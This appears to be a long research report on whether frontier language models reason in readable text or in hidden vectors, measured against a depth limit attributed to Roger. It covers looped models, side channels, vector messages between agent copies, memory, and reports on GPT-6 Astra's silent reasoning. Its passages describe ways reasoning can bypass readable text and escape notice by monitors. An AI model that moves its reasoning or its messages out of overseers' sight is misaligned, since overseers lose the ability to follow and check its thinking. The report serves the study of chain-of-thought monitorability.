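GSM8k solutions are short, and the version that researchers use to train continuous thought reduces them to bare equations of about 25 tokens. Yerram, He and Choi (2026) tested reasoning of a more realistic length in *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*. They fine-tuned two open models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

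Llama solved 61.9% of the GSM8k problems when it wrote its steps as bare equations. Coconut's published score on the same model is 45.3%. A successor called CODI, which trains a version that reasons in vectors to match the internal state of a version that writes its steps, reached 53.0%. When each step had a sentence of explanation, the gap between written reasoning and CODI was about six points.

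The next test used MATH, a set of harder problems for which the models' written solutions run to hundreds of tokens. Qwen solved 52.8% with written reasoning and 14.5% with the best latent method, while Llama solved 23.8% and 9.9%. The latent methods used far fewer steps, so the comparison was not at equal compute, but doubling CODI's latent steps from 10 to 20 lowered its score on both models.

Yerram and colleagues also found that more than half of the roughly 385,000 problems in the usual GSM8k training set reduce to just 100 structures. A model can therefore score well by learning templates, which is a reason to distrust the earlier successes. When the researchers kept some structures out of training, CODI solved only 13.8% of the four-step problems with an unfamiliar structure.

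Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2026) report better results for vectors in *A Model with No Head and Many Thoughts*. While the model reasons, a small projector replaces the part of the network that chooses words, so each step stays a vector. In models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, this raised the chance of at least one correct answer, however many attempts were allowed, and each step took less compute. One of the two models had already learned long written reasoning from DeepSeek's systems, so here too some of the reasoning ability probably came from language.

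Some methods called latent reasoning would satisfy Roger's definition anyway. Yerram and colleagues' own method, for instance, draws a few real tokens at each step and averages their vectors, and a person could read those tokens. The model in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) writes short thoughts in natural language while it is still reading the question, then adds them to the input alongside later tokens. It matched or beat ordinary chain of thought on questions that combine several facts and on tracking a changing state, and it was faster on every task. The readable format also made training more efficient, because the researchers could supply the correct thoughts in advance and process all positions in parallel.

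### Looped models at larger scale

Looping has been tested with far more compute. Geiping and colleagues trained their 3.5-billion-parameter model on about 800 billion tokens, using 4,096 graphics processors of the Frontier supercomputer. They varied the number of rounds at random around an average of 32 so that the finished model could run at different depths.

The first two attempts to train the model failed. In the first, the vectors at all positions became nearly identical, and the model made the same prediction everywhere. In the second, the model learned to ignore the loop and predicted text equally well with one round or 32. Neither problem had appeared in small trial runs. The third attempt worked with a lower learning rate and a different arrangement of the normalization steps, which keep the vectors at a stable size.

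The finished model solved no GSM8k problems with a single round of looping, and 42.1% with 32 rounds under lenient grading. The prompts contained eight worked examples with written reasoning, so the looping added to written reasoning rather than replacing it. A matching model without looping, trained on the same first 180 billion tokens, scored 2.2%, against 10.2% for the looped model at that point, but it also used much less compute. Geiping and colleagues say that training the looped model took nearly as much compute per token as training an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. By that measure, its whole training used about as much compute as that of OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens, which scored 66.2%. Some of the difference comes from OLMo 2's better data, since nobody had tuned the looped model's data mixture.

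*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests the idea at a larger scale. ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, worked with university partners to train the Ouro models, which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens. The researchers first ran the whole stack of layers eight times, but cut this to four after sudden jumps in the training loss. The smaller model scored 82.4% on a set of 500 MATH problems, against 59.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has nearly three times as many parameters. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored lower than Qwen3-4B, at 67.4% against 73.2%.

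Running the 1.4-billion-parameter model for four rounds takes about as much computation per token as running an ordinary 5.6-billion-parameter model, so Ouro saves memory but little or no computation. It was trained on about a fifth as many tokens as Qwen3-4B, and by a rough count its training used less than half the compute. But the two models were trained on different data, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the result is due to looping.

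A controlled test in the same paper is more informative. Small networks had to work out nested arithmetic expressions without writing anything. On the longest expressions, an ordinary 12-layer network got 34.8% right, while a three-layer network looped four times, which also runs 12 layers, got 92.2%. However, looping did not improve memory, as models stored about two bits of fact per parameter with or without it.

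Ouro still reasons in writing. Its "Thinking" versions learned from 8.3 million examples with written solutions, mostly in mathematics and code, and they need both the writing and the loops. The smaller version scored 2.2% on a set of olympiad problems with one loop and 71.6% with four. Running more loops than in training made results worse, and the larger version's score fell from 76.4% at four loops to 39.3% at eight. Raising the loop count is therefore not enough to make such a model think much longer in vectors.

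### Loops against ordinary layers at equal compute

A loop of N rounds costs about N times as much to train as a single round, so a lab has to compare it with a larger ordinary model that costs the same to train, as *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) argues. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) made this comparison in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, using 116 training runs. All their networks ran 20 layers per token, but some reused a block two, four or eight times while the others used separate layers.

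The looped networks predicted text worse than ordinary ones at every compute budget. According to the fitted formula, running a block r times is worth as much as having r<sup>0.46</sup> separate blocks, so four rounds give the benefit of about 1.9 blocks but use the compute of four. A looped model with 410 million parameters did as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. The gap remained in a test with about 20 times the compute of the largest run in the main series.

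*SMELT* (2026), from researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found the opposite for mixture-of-experts models. These hold many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. A designer can therefore offset the compute of a second round by making the network narrower, then add experts to restore the lost parameters. The researchers matched compute per token, total parameters and memory for stored vectors, and trained models with up to 54 billion parameters. The looped versions needed 6.8% to 18.0% less training compute to predict text equally well. Their advantage was largest on code and grew with scale.

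The two results are compatible because Schwethelm and colleagues had to give up parameters to loop, and SMELT's design restores them. Since large models commonly use experts, SMELT is probably the better guide to what a big lab would find.

SMELT's best recipe loops only the middle half of the layers, and only twice; three or four rounds did worse. In a network as deep as GPT-3, that makes 144 layers, or 576 operations per token. *Parcae* (2026) reports that the best number of rounds rises with training compute, but that extra rounds added after training help less and less. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* likewise fits accuracy to the logarithm of depth, so each doubling of depth adds the same amount of accuracy. Geiping's design would need 6,250 rounds to pass Roger's limit. Getting there from two rounds would take more than eleven doublings, each of which roughly doubles the compute. Labs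 therefore have hardly any reason to use that many rounds, though they have good reason to adopt loops.

### Channels that run beside the words

A looped model can fail Roger's test in another way. Each round normally stores its own vectors for attention, so four rounds take four times the memory. Zhu and colleagues found that while Ouro is writing its answer, it can keep only the fourth round's vectors and use them in every round. Accuracy on GSM8k fell only from 78.92% to 78.85%.

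This saving lets results return from the top of the stack to the bottom by a path that bypasses the words, because the first round at a new token now reads vectors that the fourth round computed at earlier tokens. In the smaller Ouro model, each new token can lengthen the path by three rounds of 24 layers, or 288 operations, so the path passes 100,000 operations after about 350 tokens. Sheffield and colleagues described this kind of exception in general terms, and this is an example in a working model. Geiping and colleagues tried something similar by starting each token's loop from the previous token's final state, which saved one or two rounds per token. At 32 rounds, that path would exceed the limit within 200 tokens.

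Roger's wording excludes any such channel, however little the model uses it, so a lab could break the condition just to save memory. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, because the model would still write readable text.

In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) built such a channel on purpose. With every token, their model, LIFT, passes on its probabilities for the 1,024 most likely next tokens, combined into one vector. To keep training parallel, a finished "teacher" model supplies the vectors in advance. LIFT uses its own vectors in the last tenth of training.

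On the cup-shuffling task, an ordinary two-layer network solved lists of up to six instructions but did no better than chance on lists of twelve. A two-layer LIFT network with a recurrent teacher solved 96% of lists of 32, though it was trained on lists of at most 16. A billion-parameter LIFT language model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 18.8, compared with 19.2 for an ordinary transformer with the same compute. In a separate test with smaller models, LIFT only matched the ordinary transformer. Two rival methods, which approximate the vectors through repeated passes, did worse on nearly every measure.

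The compute count favors LIFT somewhat because it includes running the teacher but not training it, and the teacher had trained on twice as much text as LIFT. The largest gains came on sums and sequence puzzles that the models had to answer without written steps, so it is unclear how much the channel would add for a model that reasons in writing.

A LIFT model as deep as GPT-3 would break Roger's limit after 261 tokens. A person can read a list of likely words, but a thousand weighted candidates for each word seem far too many to show with the color-coding Roger allows.

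### Diffusion, sentence vectors and bytes

Text diffusion models, which produce text by refining it in steps, usually meet the definition because only tokens carry over from one step to the next, as in LLaDA, or because there are few steps, as in DiffusionGemma. Researchers have begun to put loops inside these models too, according to *Truncate or Not?* (2026), but the loops would seldom change whether a model meets the definition. For example, a 50-layer diffusion model with four loops in each of 48 steps would perform 38,400 operations before finalizing its text, even if vectors passed between all the steps.

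Concept models, which Barrault and colleagues at Meta proposed in 2024, are a more serious challenge. The network predicts a vector that stands for the whole next sentence, and a decoder turns the vector into words. If the network then takes the decoded sentence as input, the wordless stretch ends with each sentence. If it takes its own vector instead, the stretch keeps growing even though a reader sees only normal prose, and a network as deep as GPT-3 would cross the limit at the 261st sentence. Hao and colleagues describe these models as using diffusion, which takes several passes for each sentence. With 40 passes, the network would cross the limit in the seventh sentence.

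Byte-level models read and write the numerical codes for characters instead of whole tokens. Roger would almost certainly count them as text-based, because their output is ordinary text and every step ends with a choice from a finite list. A strict reader of Roger's phrase "words or pieces of words" might hesitate, since fewer than half of the 256 possible bytes stand for a printable English character.

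### Models that send each other vectors

Several copies of a model can work on a problem together, normally by exchanging written messages. Hao and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment by Pham and colleagues in which models instead debated through embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at a network's input. A single vector can combine several candidate words.

Whether such a group passes Roger's test depends on how it composes its messages. If all the vectors in a message come from one forward pass, each message adds 384 operations at GPT-3's depth, and the group can exchange up to 260 messages and still pass. If each vector in a message also depends on the one before it, a group sending 100 vectors per message fails by the third message.

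Different models also lack common coordinates for their internal vectors, so one network cannot simply read the other's. Tirosh and colleagues met this problem when they designed LIFT. Its teacher therefore supplies probabilities over tokens, which mean the same thing to any two models with the same vocabulary. The transfer worked surprisingly well in training. LIFT learned to solve all of the 12-step cup lists with vectors from an ordinary teacher that solved 3% of them. A lab that runs thousands of copies of one model would not have the coordinate problem, so vector messages seem most likely to appear first in teams of such copies.

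### From small models to frontier training

The results for loops probably carry over to large models better than the results for continuous thought. SMELT measured the advantage of loops across a range of model sizes and found that it grew with size, but the reported saving of 14.7% is at a budget only about 1/300 of GPT-3's training compute. A saving of that size is worth having, which would fit the suspicions about GPT-6 Astra.

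The evidence on continuous thought comes from much smaller experiments. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced Coconut on three networks, the largest with 4 billion parameters. A method that fails at this size may still work in larger models. When researchers introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, it did little for small models but helped large ones a great deal, and latent reasoning might follow the same pattern. Most of these experiments also trained models to replace existing written solutions with vectors, which limits what the models can learn to do with them. Large-scale reinforcement learning is the more important test because it could let a model discover its own way of using vectors.

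That test faces practical obstacles. Zhu and colleagues tried reinforcement learning on Ouro and got no improvement, partly because the standard software for generating attempts quickly is built for models in which every token takes the same path through the network. They also suspect that such small models had little room to improve. LIFT faces a different problem at the frontier, because no stronger model exists to serve as the teacher. A lab could use its previous model, but Tirosh and colleagues leave open what happens when LIFT trains far longer than its teacher did.

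The biggest gap between these experiments and Roger's question is the length of the chains. CODI's accuracy on MATH was already falling between 10 and 20 thoughts, while a model as deep as GPT-3 would need more than 260 thoughts in a row to fail the definition. A channel beside the words, like LIFT's or the one in Ouro's shared memory, reaches that length with much less new training, because the model keeps the written reasoning it already has. If vectors cause the first transformative AI to fail Roger's test, they will more likely run alongside a readable chain of thought than replace it.

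## How the leading systems of 2026 reason and remember

The leading labs' commercial models are far larger than those in these experiments, and they still do their longest reasoning in writing. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, traces the method to a research project called RLSlow. Its results in mid-2023 convinced the company that it could train models to form their own chains of thought, and that the training would keep producing gains at larger scale. OpenAI released its first such model, o1-preview, in 2024. Pachocki still attributes a lot of the models' ability to written reasoning, though newer models can do more without it than older ones could.

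### How labs train models to reason in writing

Labs do this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model learns steps that most published text leaves out, such as checking a result and starting again. Raschka, who wrote a book on building reasoning models, gives the example of finding two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21. A model might try 5 and 5, calculate that the product is 25, and then try 3 and 7.

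Pachocki says OpenAI tries to score only the results of a model's reasoning. This gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in its chain of thought, but also none to keep it readable.

Some models' reasoning shows signs of drifting away from plain English. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, some Chinese models reason in a mixture of English and Chinese, and other models develop a strange jargon. The mixture still meets Roger's standard because many people read both languages, and jargon meets it as long as somebody can follow it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Irving, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) described reasoning in human language as a fragile opportunity for AI safety. Pachocki and Roger were among the co-authors.

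### Tools and messages

Most of these models now also work as agents. The software around the model, called a harness, gives it a task, carries out the commands it writes and adds the results to its input. To operate an ordinary computer program, the model receives a screenshot, writes a mouse or keyboard action, and repeats this with each new screenshot until the task succeeds or fails. Raschka cites reports that OpenAI bought tens of thousands of Macs for models to practice on.

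Even when such a model works on a picture, everything it does passes through tokens. Raschka had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, redraw a portrait in a browser version of MS Paint. The model could see the half-finished drawing but could change it only by writing mouse actions, and each action ended a stretch of wordless computation.

Tools raise a problem with Roger's wording. An agent that does AI research will launch training runs, and training a 100-layer network for 1,000 steps takes about 800,000 serial operations with no words between them, counting both the forward pass and the backward pass that computes the corrections. If those operations counted as part of "generating an answer", every automated AI researcher would fail the test, whatever its design. Roger almost certainly means the system's own thinking and not the experiments it runs, but the market's wording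 doesn't make this distinction.

Agents also write to people and to one another. OpenAI says that in Codex, its coding tool, Astra can ask the user a question and carry on with the parts of the job that don't depend on the reply. Pachocki says that current models' reasoning increasingly blends with such exchanges, both with people and with other AIs. As long as the messages are in words, the longest stretch without words is no longer for a team of thousands of agents than for a single agent.

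### Long projects

Pachocki writes that reasoning models can now carry out research projects and are starting to advance science. Such work can take far more writing than Roger's test requires.

If a lab set 10,000 agents to work on one problem for 100 hours, their combined working time would be more than a century. Each agent, writing 50 tokens a second, would produce 18 million tokens in 100 hours. At GPT-3's depth, that would take about 7 billion serial operations, thousands of times the number Roger requires for long thoughts. But at most 384 of those operations would run between one token and the next.

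If Pachocki is right, written reasoning is good enough for at least some research. It is not yet clear that text is the best medium for it, because models built to reason in vectors have mostly been small and experimental. Pachocki also notes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Ability in mathematics and code is easy to measure, and both are unusually easy to put into text.

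### The report about GPT-6 Astra

Two days before OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, 2026, The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth (*OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*). This would let Astra do more computation before each token, so it would need to write less. The claim came from an anonymous source, whom the newspaper described as someone "with knowledge of Astra's development" (quoted in Hashim 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

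Pachocki replied on X the next day but neither confirmed nor denied recurrent depth. He said that the depth of the computation graph (its number of serial steps) for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He also complained of "confused reporting" and said that chains of thought were becoming harder to rely on for reasons unrelated to architecture.

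When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI pointed back to this post. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, adds that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. That comes close to admitting that OpenAI uses looping, but the wording is Kahn's paraphrase, and OpenAI has only promised to share more about the architecture later.

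Outside commentators mostly believe the report. Raschka calls it a rumor without official confirmation but thinks Astra is highly likely to loop, partly because looping has done well in published studies. Raschka also notes that Pachocki's statement would be just as true of a model with twice as many ordinary layers, and suspects that better training data and methods explain most of Astra's performance. The newsletter Understanding AI treats the looping as established.

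Some coverage made the change sound larger than the evidence suggests. Astra still has a readable chain of thought, although Kahn writes that a looped transformer's only output in natural language is the final answer. Understanding AI explains that Astra can often answer fairly easy problems directly but writes out its reasoning on harder ones, more briefly than earlier models did. SMELT, which compared models at equal compute, found that looping saved at most 18%, while Kahn cites studies in which it cut computing costs by 50% to 90%.

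### Astra against Roger's limit

OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten uses 120 as an illustration, which gives 480 serial operations per token at four per layer. If Astra is twice as deep, it performs 960, about a hundredth of the 100,000 that Roger allows between words. The exact layer count hardly matters, because a model twice as deep as GPT-4 would exceed that limit only if GPT-4 had more than 12,500 layers, and GPT-3 had 96.

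*Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*, a longer version of Roger's question, says that GPT-4 writing 10,000 tokens would qualify as primarily using text. A model with at most twice GPT-4's depth also qualifies, and it reaches a million operations, the minimum for long thoughts, after about 1,040 tokens.

A 120-layer network would exceed the limit if it ran all its layers 209 times for each token, since 208 passes come to 99,840 operations. If it looped only the middle 60 layers, it would need 416 passes. Either way, each token would take about 209 times as much computation as in an unlooped model, so the computation that now produces 10,000 tokens of reasoning would produce only 48. Astral Codex Ten says labs must balance the quality of each token against the number of tokens, and guesses that OpenAI settled on two to four rounds.

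These calculations assume that the loop starts again at every token. If Astra shared its stored vectors between rounds, as the Ouro models can, it would have a channel that bypasses the words. With two rounds of 120 layers, the path through that channel would exceed 100,000 operations after about 210 tokens, only a paragraph or two.

Pachocki's statement seems to rule out such a channel, because the channel would make the computation graph of a long answer hundreds of times deeper than GPT-4's. But if his figure describes a single forward pass, rather than paths that run from token to token, the statement would still be accurate even if Astra had one. Nothing in the reporting suggests that it does.

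Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small downloadable model released in July 2026, shows that the channel is optional. Its developers have described its loop, which runs the model's 22 layers twice, for 176 operations per token. Raschka reports that they tried sharing stored vectors between the two passes. This halved the memory needed but made the model worse, so they released the version that keeps each pass's vectors separate. They also tried three passes but decided the gain was too small to justify a third pass.

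### Harder problems without written steps

Loops are far from breaking Roger's rule, but the newest models are writing less for a given result. Researchers measure this by having a model answer without writing any reasoning first and finding its 50% time horizon, which is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time.

Redwood Research found in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on competition-style mathematics, and that the figure had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times used in that study.

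In a broader 2026 study, *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of questions about mathematics, code, general knowledge and other subjects. GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes. The horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a wide margin of error (167 to 691 days).

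The second measure was the number of tokens that o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, needed to solve the same question in writing. GPT-5.5 could directly answer about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed 1,500 tokens. If the trend continues, the 2030 figures would be about 25 minutes on the first measure and 12,000 tokens on the second.

But written reasoning has improved faster. Ward and colleagues compare their trend with one from an earlier study of software tasks, in which models could write without limit and the horizon doubled every 182 days. At those rates, the horizon with writing roughly quadruples in the time it takes the horizon without writing to double. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because, according to Ward and colleagues, most of the gains since then have come from written reasoning.

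Astra did not fit the slower trend. According to Subramani, early tests suggested a horizon of about 30 minutes without written steps, compared with two or three minutes for earlier models. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". Understanding AI cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. If Fable solved a task half the time, Astra would solve it about 90% of the time at those odds.

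Subramani at first suspected that Astra had seen the test problems during training, and so wrote new ones. Each question took several steps, and each step depended on the answer to the one before. In one family of questions, the model had to identify the inventor a capital's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The easiest version named the capital, while the harder ones required the model to work it out first. Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to give the answer as their first word.

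| How the question identified the capital | Astra, % correct | Sol, % correct | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name: Belgrade | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| As the capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| The same, with the river described as the longest one through Ulm | 62 | 4 | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as one would expect of a network with a fixed depth. Subramani puts its limit at four or five links when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. Both models failed every time they tried to decode a short message in cipher. A person who knew the facts could answer most of these questions within two minutes, so a 30-minute horizon on mathematics doesn't carry over to every kind of problem. Subramani wrote only 24 questions and describes the test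 as informal, but a gap between 70% and zero over 50 attempts is too large to be luck.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows what caused the jump. Pachocki attributes the general trend to better pretraining, which makes models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. Subramani finds that too vague and suggests looping as the mechanism. Networks tend to look up particular facts in particular layers, so a model that finds the second fact too late in the stack to look up the third could do so on the next pass through the layers. Raschka sees shorter chains of thought as a normal side effect of ability, since a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, writes 80% more tokens to get similar results, and nobody attributes that difference to Sol's architecture.

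The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reports that many of the properties that make AI agents easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

Even a large improvement in silent reasoning would not by itself make a system fail Roger's test. The test counts operations across everything the model writes while producing its answer, including code and reports. A one-word answer takes perhaps 960 operations, far too few for long thoughts, but a model of Astra's assumed depth passes once it writes more than about 1,040 tokens. An AI that speeds up research 30-fold will surely write more than that. Better silent reasoning affects how much of the thinking a reader would find in the text, which Roger's definition doesn't measure.

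Developers also have some control over how much their models write. According to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Pachocki told reporters that one option for OpenAI was to find ways to make models "more verbose" in their chains of thought.

### Memory in words and memory in vectors

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before releasing it, so an agent has to store what it learns during a task outside the weights, mostly as text. The simplest memory is the session record, which the model rereads through attention each time it writes a token. This record has a maximum length, which an agent that works for days will exceed. The harness then has the model write a summary, removes the older text and lets the model continue from the summary. This step is called compaction.

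Compaction limits the information a model can carry forward more than ordinary writing does. While the full record is available, the model can still use vectors computed at earlier positions when it produces a later token. A full compaction removes those vectors, so the model's only information about the earlier work is in the remaining text. A summary of 2,000 tokens, each chosen from a list of 100,000, can hold at most about 33,000 bits, however many days of work it replaces.

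Agents also read and write files. Programmers commonly put instructions for them in plain text files such as AGENTS.md, which gives the rules of a project, and SKILL.md, which explains how to do a particular job. Raschka passes on the advice to delete or archive some of these files, because newer models work out the methods for themselves and old instructions can hold them back. An agent still needs notes on anything it could not have worked out, such as which experiments failed last week.

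Kahn describes a newer technique, Prefix Sliding, that keeps the original prompt and the last several thousand tokens of reasoning and discards many of the tokens in between. Kahn lists it, along with looping, as a method that can destroy part of a chain of thought. It is harmless for Roger's purposes because the model still writes each token before the software drops it, so the longest wordless stretch stays the same. A developer who wants the full record can save a copy.

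Deployed systems do store vectors as well, though the ones that an ordinary transformer keeps for attention don't lengthen the wordless path.

Some released models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, replace most of their attention layers with layers that update a running state at every token. This state is a memory that people can't read, and it passes directly from one token to the next. If each update counted as one serial operation, such a model would reach Roger's limit after 100,000 tokens, which a long task can easily involve. But these updates are simple enough in form for a computer to merge them in pairs, so merging 100,000 of them takes about 17 rounds. Counting rounds is more sensible and puts these models far below the limit, although Roger's wording leaves unclear which count to use.

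More powerful kinds of vector memory are still at the research stage. Raschka describes the Full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026 that mixes the final vector of each forward pass into the input for the next token. A billion-parameter version wrote shorter reasoning on a set of mathematics problems and was at least as accurate. Its reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained it to follow instructions, as every commercial model must be. At GPT-3's depth, this design, like LIFT, would fail Roger's test after 261 tokens.

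A model that saved vectors from one session to the next, as Sheffield and colleagues imagine, could also exceed the limit. If each session added one pass of 960 operations to the wordless path, the path would exceed the limit in the 105th session. But Roger's limit applies to generating a single answer, so whether the model had exceeded it would depend on whether 105 sessions of work on one project count as one answer.

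The most ambitious alternative is continual learning, in which a model keeps changing its weights as it works. People learn roughly this way, and an AI that could do it would need notes much less. Each update takes a forward pass and a backward pass, about 1,920 operations for a network of Astra's assumed depth. The next update starts from the changed weights, so the chain of operations continues without passing through words, even if the model learns only from its own readable notes. Fifty-three updates during one task would put the chain over the limit. Ordinary training creates far longer chains of this kind, but it ends before the model starts on an answer, so Roger's rule doesn't count it.

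## Scaling measurements and the supply of text

Labs are unlikely to abandon language models while those models keep improving at a price the labs will pay. For years the main way to improve them was to train larger networks on more text. Researchers describe the gains with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training text. To measure loss, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token of a test text, then average over the tokens. A model with a loss of 2 typically gives the right token a probability of about 13.5%.

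### What more text buys

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), fitting it to more than 400 networks:

L = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to limited text. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

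Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test the formula, has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. For this model, the formula's three terms are 1.69, 0.083 and 0.163, which add up to a loss of about 1.94. Doubling the text multiplies the last term by 2<sup>−0.28</sup>, or 0.82, which lowers the loss by 0.029. Doubling the parameters instead would take the same extra compute and lower the loss by 0.018. Each further doubling of the text removes 18% of what is left of the text term, so halving that term takes about 12 times as much text.

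| Training text for a 70-billion-parameter model | Loss due to limited text | Total loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens (Chinchilla) | 0.163 | 1.94 | 14.4% |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.134 | 1.91 | 14.8% |
| 15 trillion (Meta's Llama 3, 2024) | 0.084 | 1.86 | 15.6% |
| 400 trillion (roughly all usable public text) | 0.033 | 1.81 | 16.4% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.77 | 17.0% |

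The last two rows extend the formula far beyond the training runs it was fitted to. If it still holds there, most of the improvement in prediction that human text can provide comes before the text runs out. But no fixed rule converts loss into ability, and a small drop in loss can come with a large gain on hard tasks.

The 2022 formula corrected one from 2020, when Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that labs should use most of their extra compute to make models bigger. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Kaplan's team had extrapolated from the early part of training runs, which made large, briefly trained models look better than they were. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, should have been a quarter of its size and trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla, which was built to those specifications, outperformed Gopher.

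If the exponents a and b are equal, the best number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)<sup>1/a</sup> at every compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that with an exponent of 0.35, B would have to be about 2.85 times A to give the usual figure of 20 tokens per parameter. The fitted exponents are only roughly equal, so 20 is a rule of thumb.

Labs have since moved away from that rule because it covers only the cost of training. A smaller model trained for longer uses up text faster but is cheaper to run, which matters when millions of people use it. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on nearly 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the rule recommends, and the 70-billion version on about 10 times as many.

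### How much human text there is

The most widely used estimate of the supply of text comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) starts with the size of Google's index, which holds about 250 billion web pages, with a 95% range of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text and a token takes about four bytes, so the index holds around 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each figure gave a median of 510 trillion tokens and a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

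Epoch AI judged from filtering experiments that only 10% to 40% of web text, after duplicates are removed, is good enough for training. It then multiplied its estimate by three to five, because a model can learn more from a text by training on it several times. After these adjustments, it estimates the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

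Villalobos and colleagues projected demand by averaging two forecasts. One extended the historical growth in training sets, about 2.4-fold a year, from around 10 trillion tokens in 2024, and the other was based on how much compute labs could afford. On this projection, demand would meet supply between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, in a training run of about 400 trillion tokens and 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> arithmetic operations. If labs train on five times as many tokens per parameter as the rule of thumb recommends, this would happen a year earlier.

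According to PBS, Epoch first forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2026, then moved the date later, partly because researchers had learned to make better use of the text they had. Epoch does not seem to have revised the forecast since. Data Stewards reports that the AI Index Report 2026 still gave the range 2026 to 2032.

A rough check also gives a date of about 2028. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Epoch AI also finds that training compute grows about fivefold a year, and at that rate a run 100 times larger would come a little under three years after Grok 4. But about half of Grok 4's compute seems to have gone into reinforcement learning, which needs little new human text. Counting only the other half delays the date by about five months, and a further shift toward reinforcement learning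 would delay it more.

### Repeating text, buying it and generating it

Training on the same text again is the simplest way around a shortage. Muennighoff and colleagues measured its value in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an "effective" amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e<sup>−R/R\*</sup>)

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R\* is a constant estimated at about 15. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives a similar summary of the 2023 results: four passes work almost as well as new text, useful gains continue to about 16 passes, and gains end at about 40.

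*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that extra passes can make a model worse, because it starts to memorize its training text. The formula doesn't allow for this. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that keeping separate terms for model size and data also fits badly once text repeats, and they proposed a law that links the two. They also found that hiding random tokens from an ordinary language model during training, a technique borrowed from text diffusion models, helped as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, that would postpone a shortage by less than four months.

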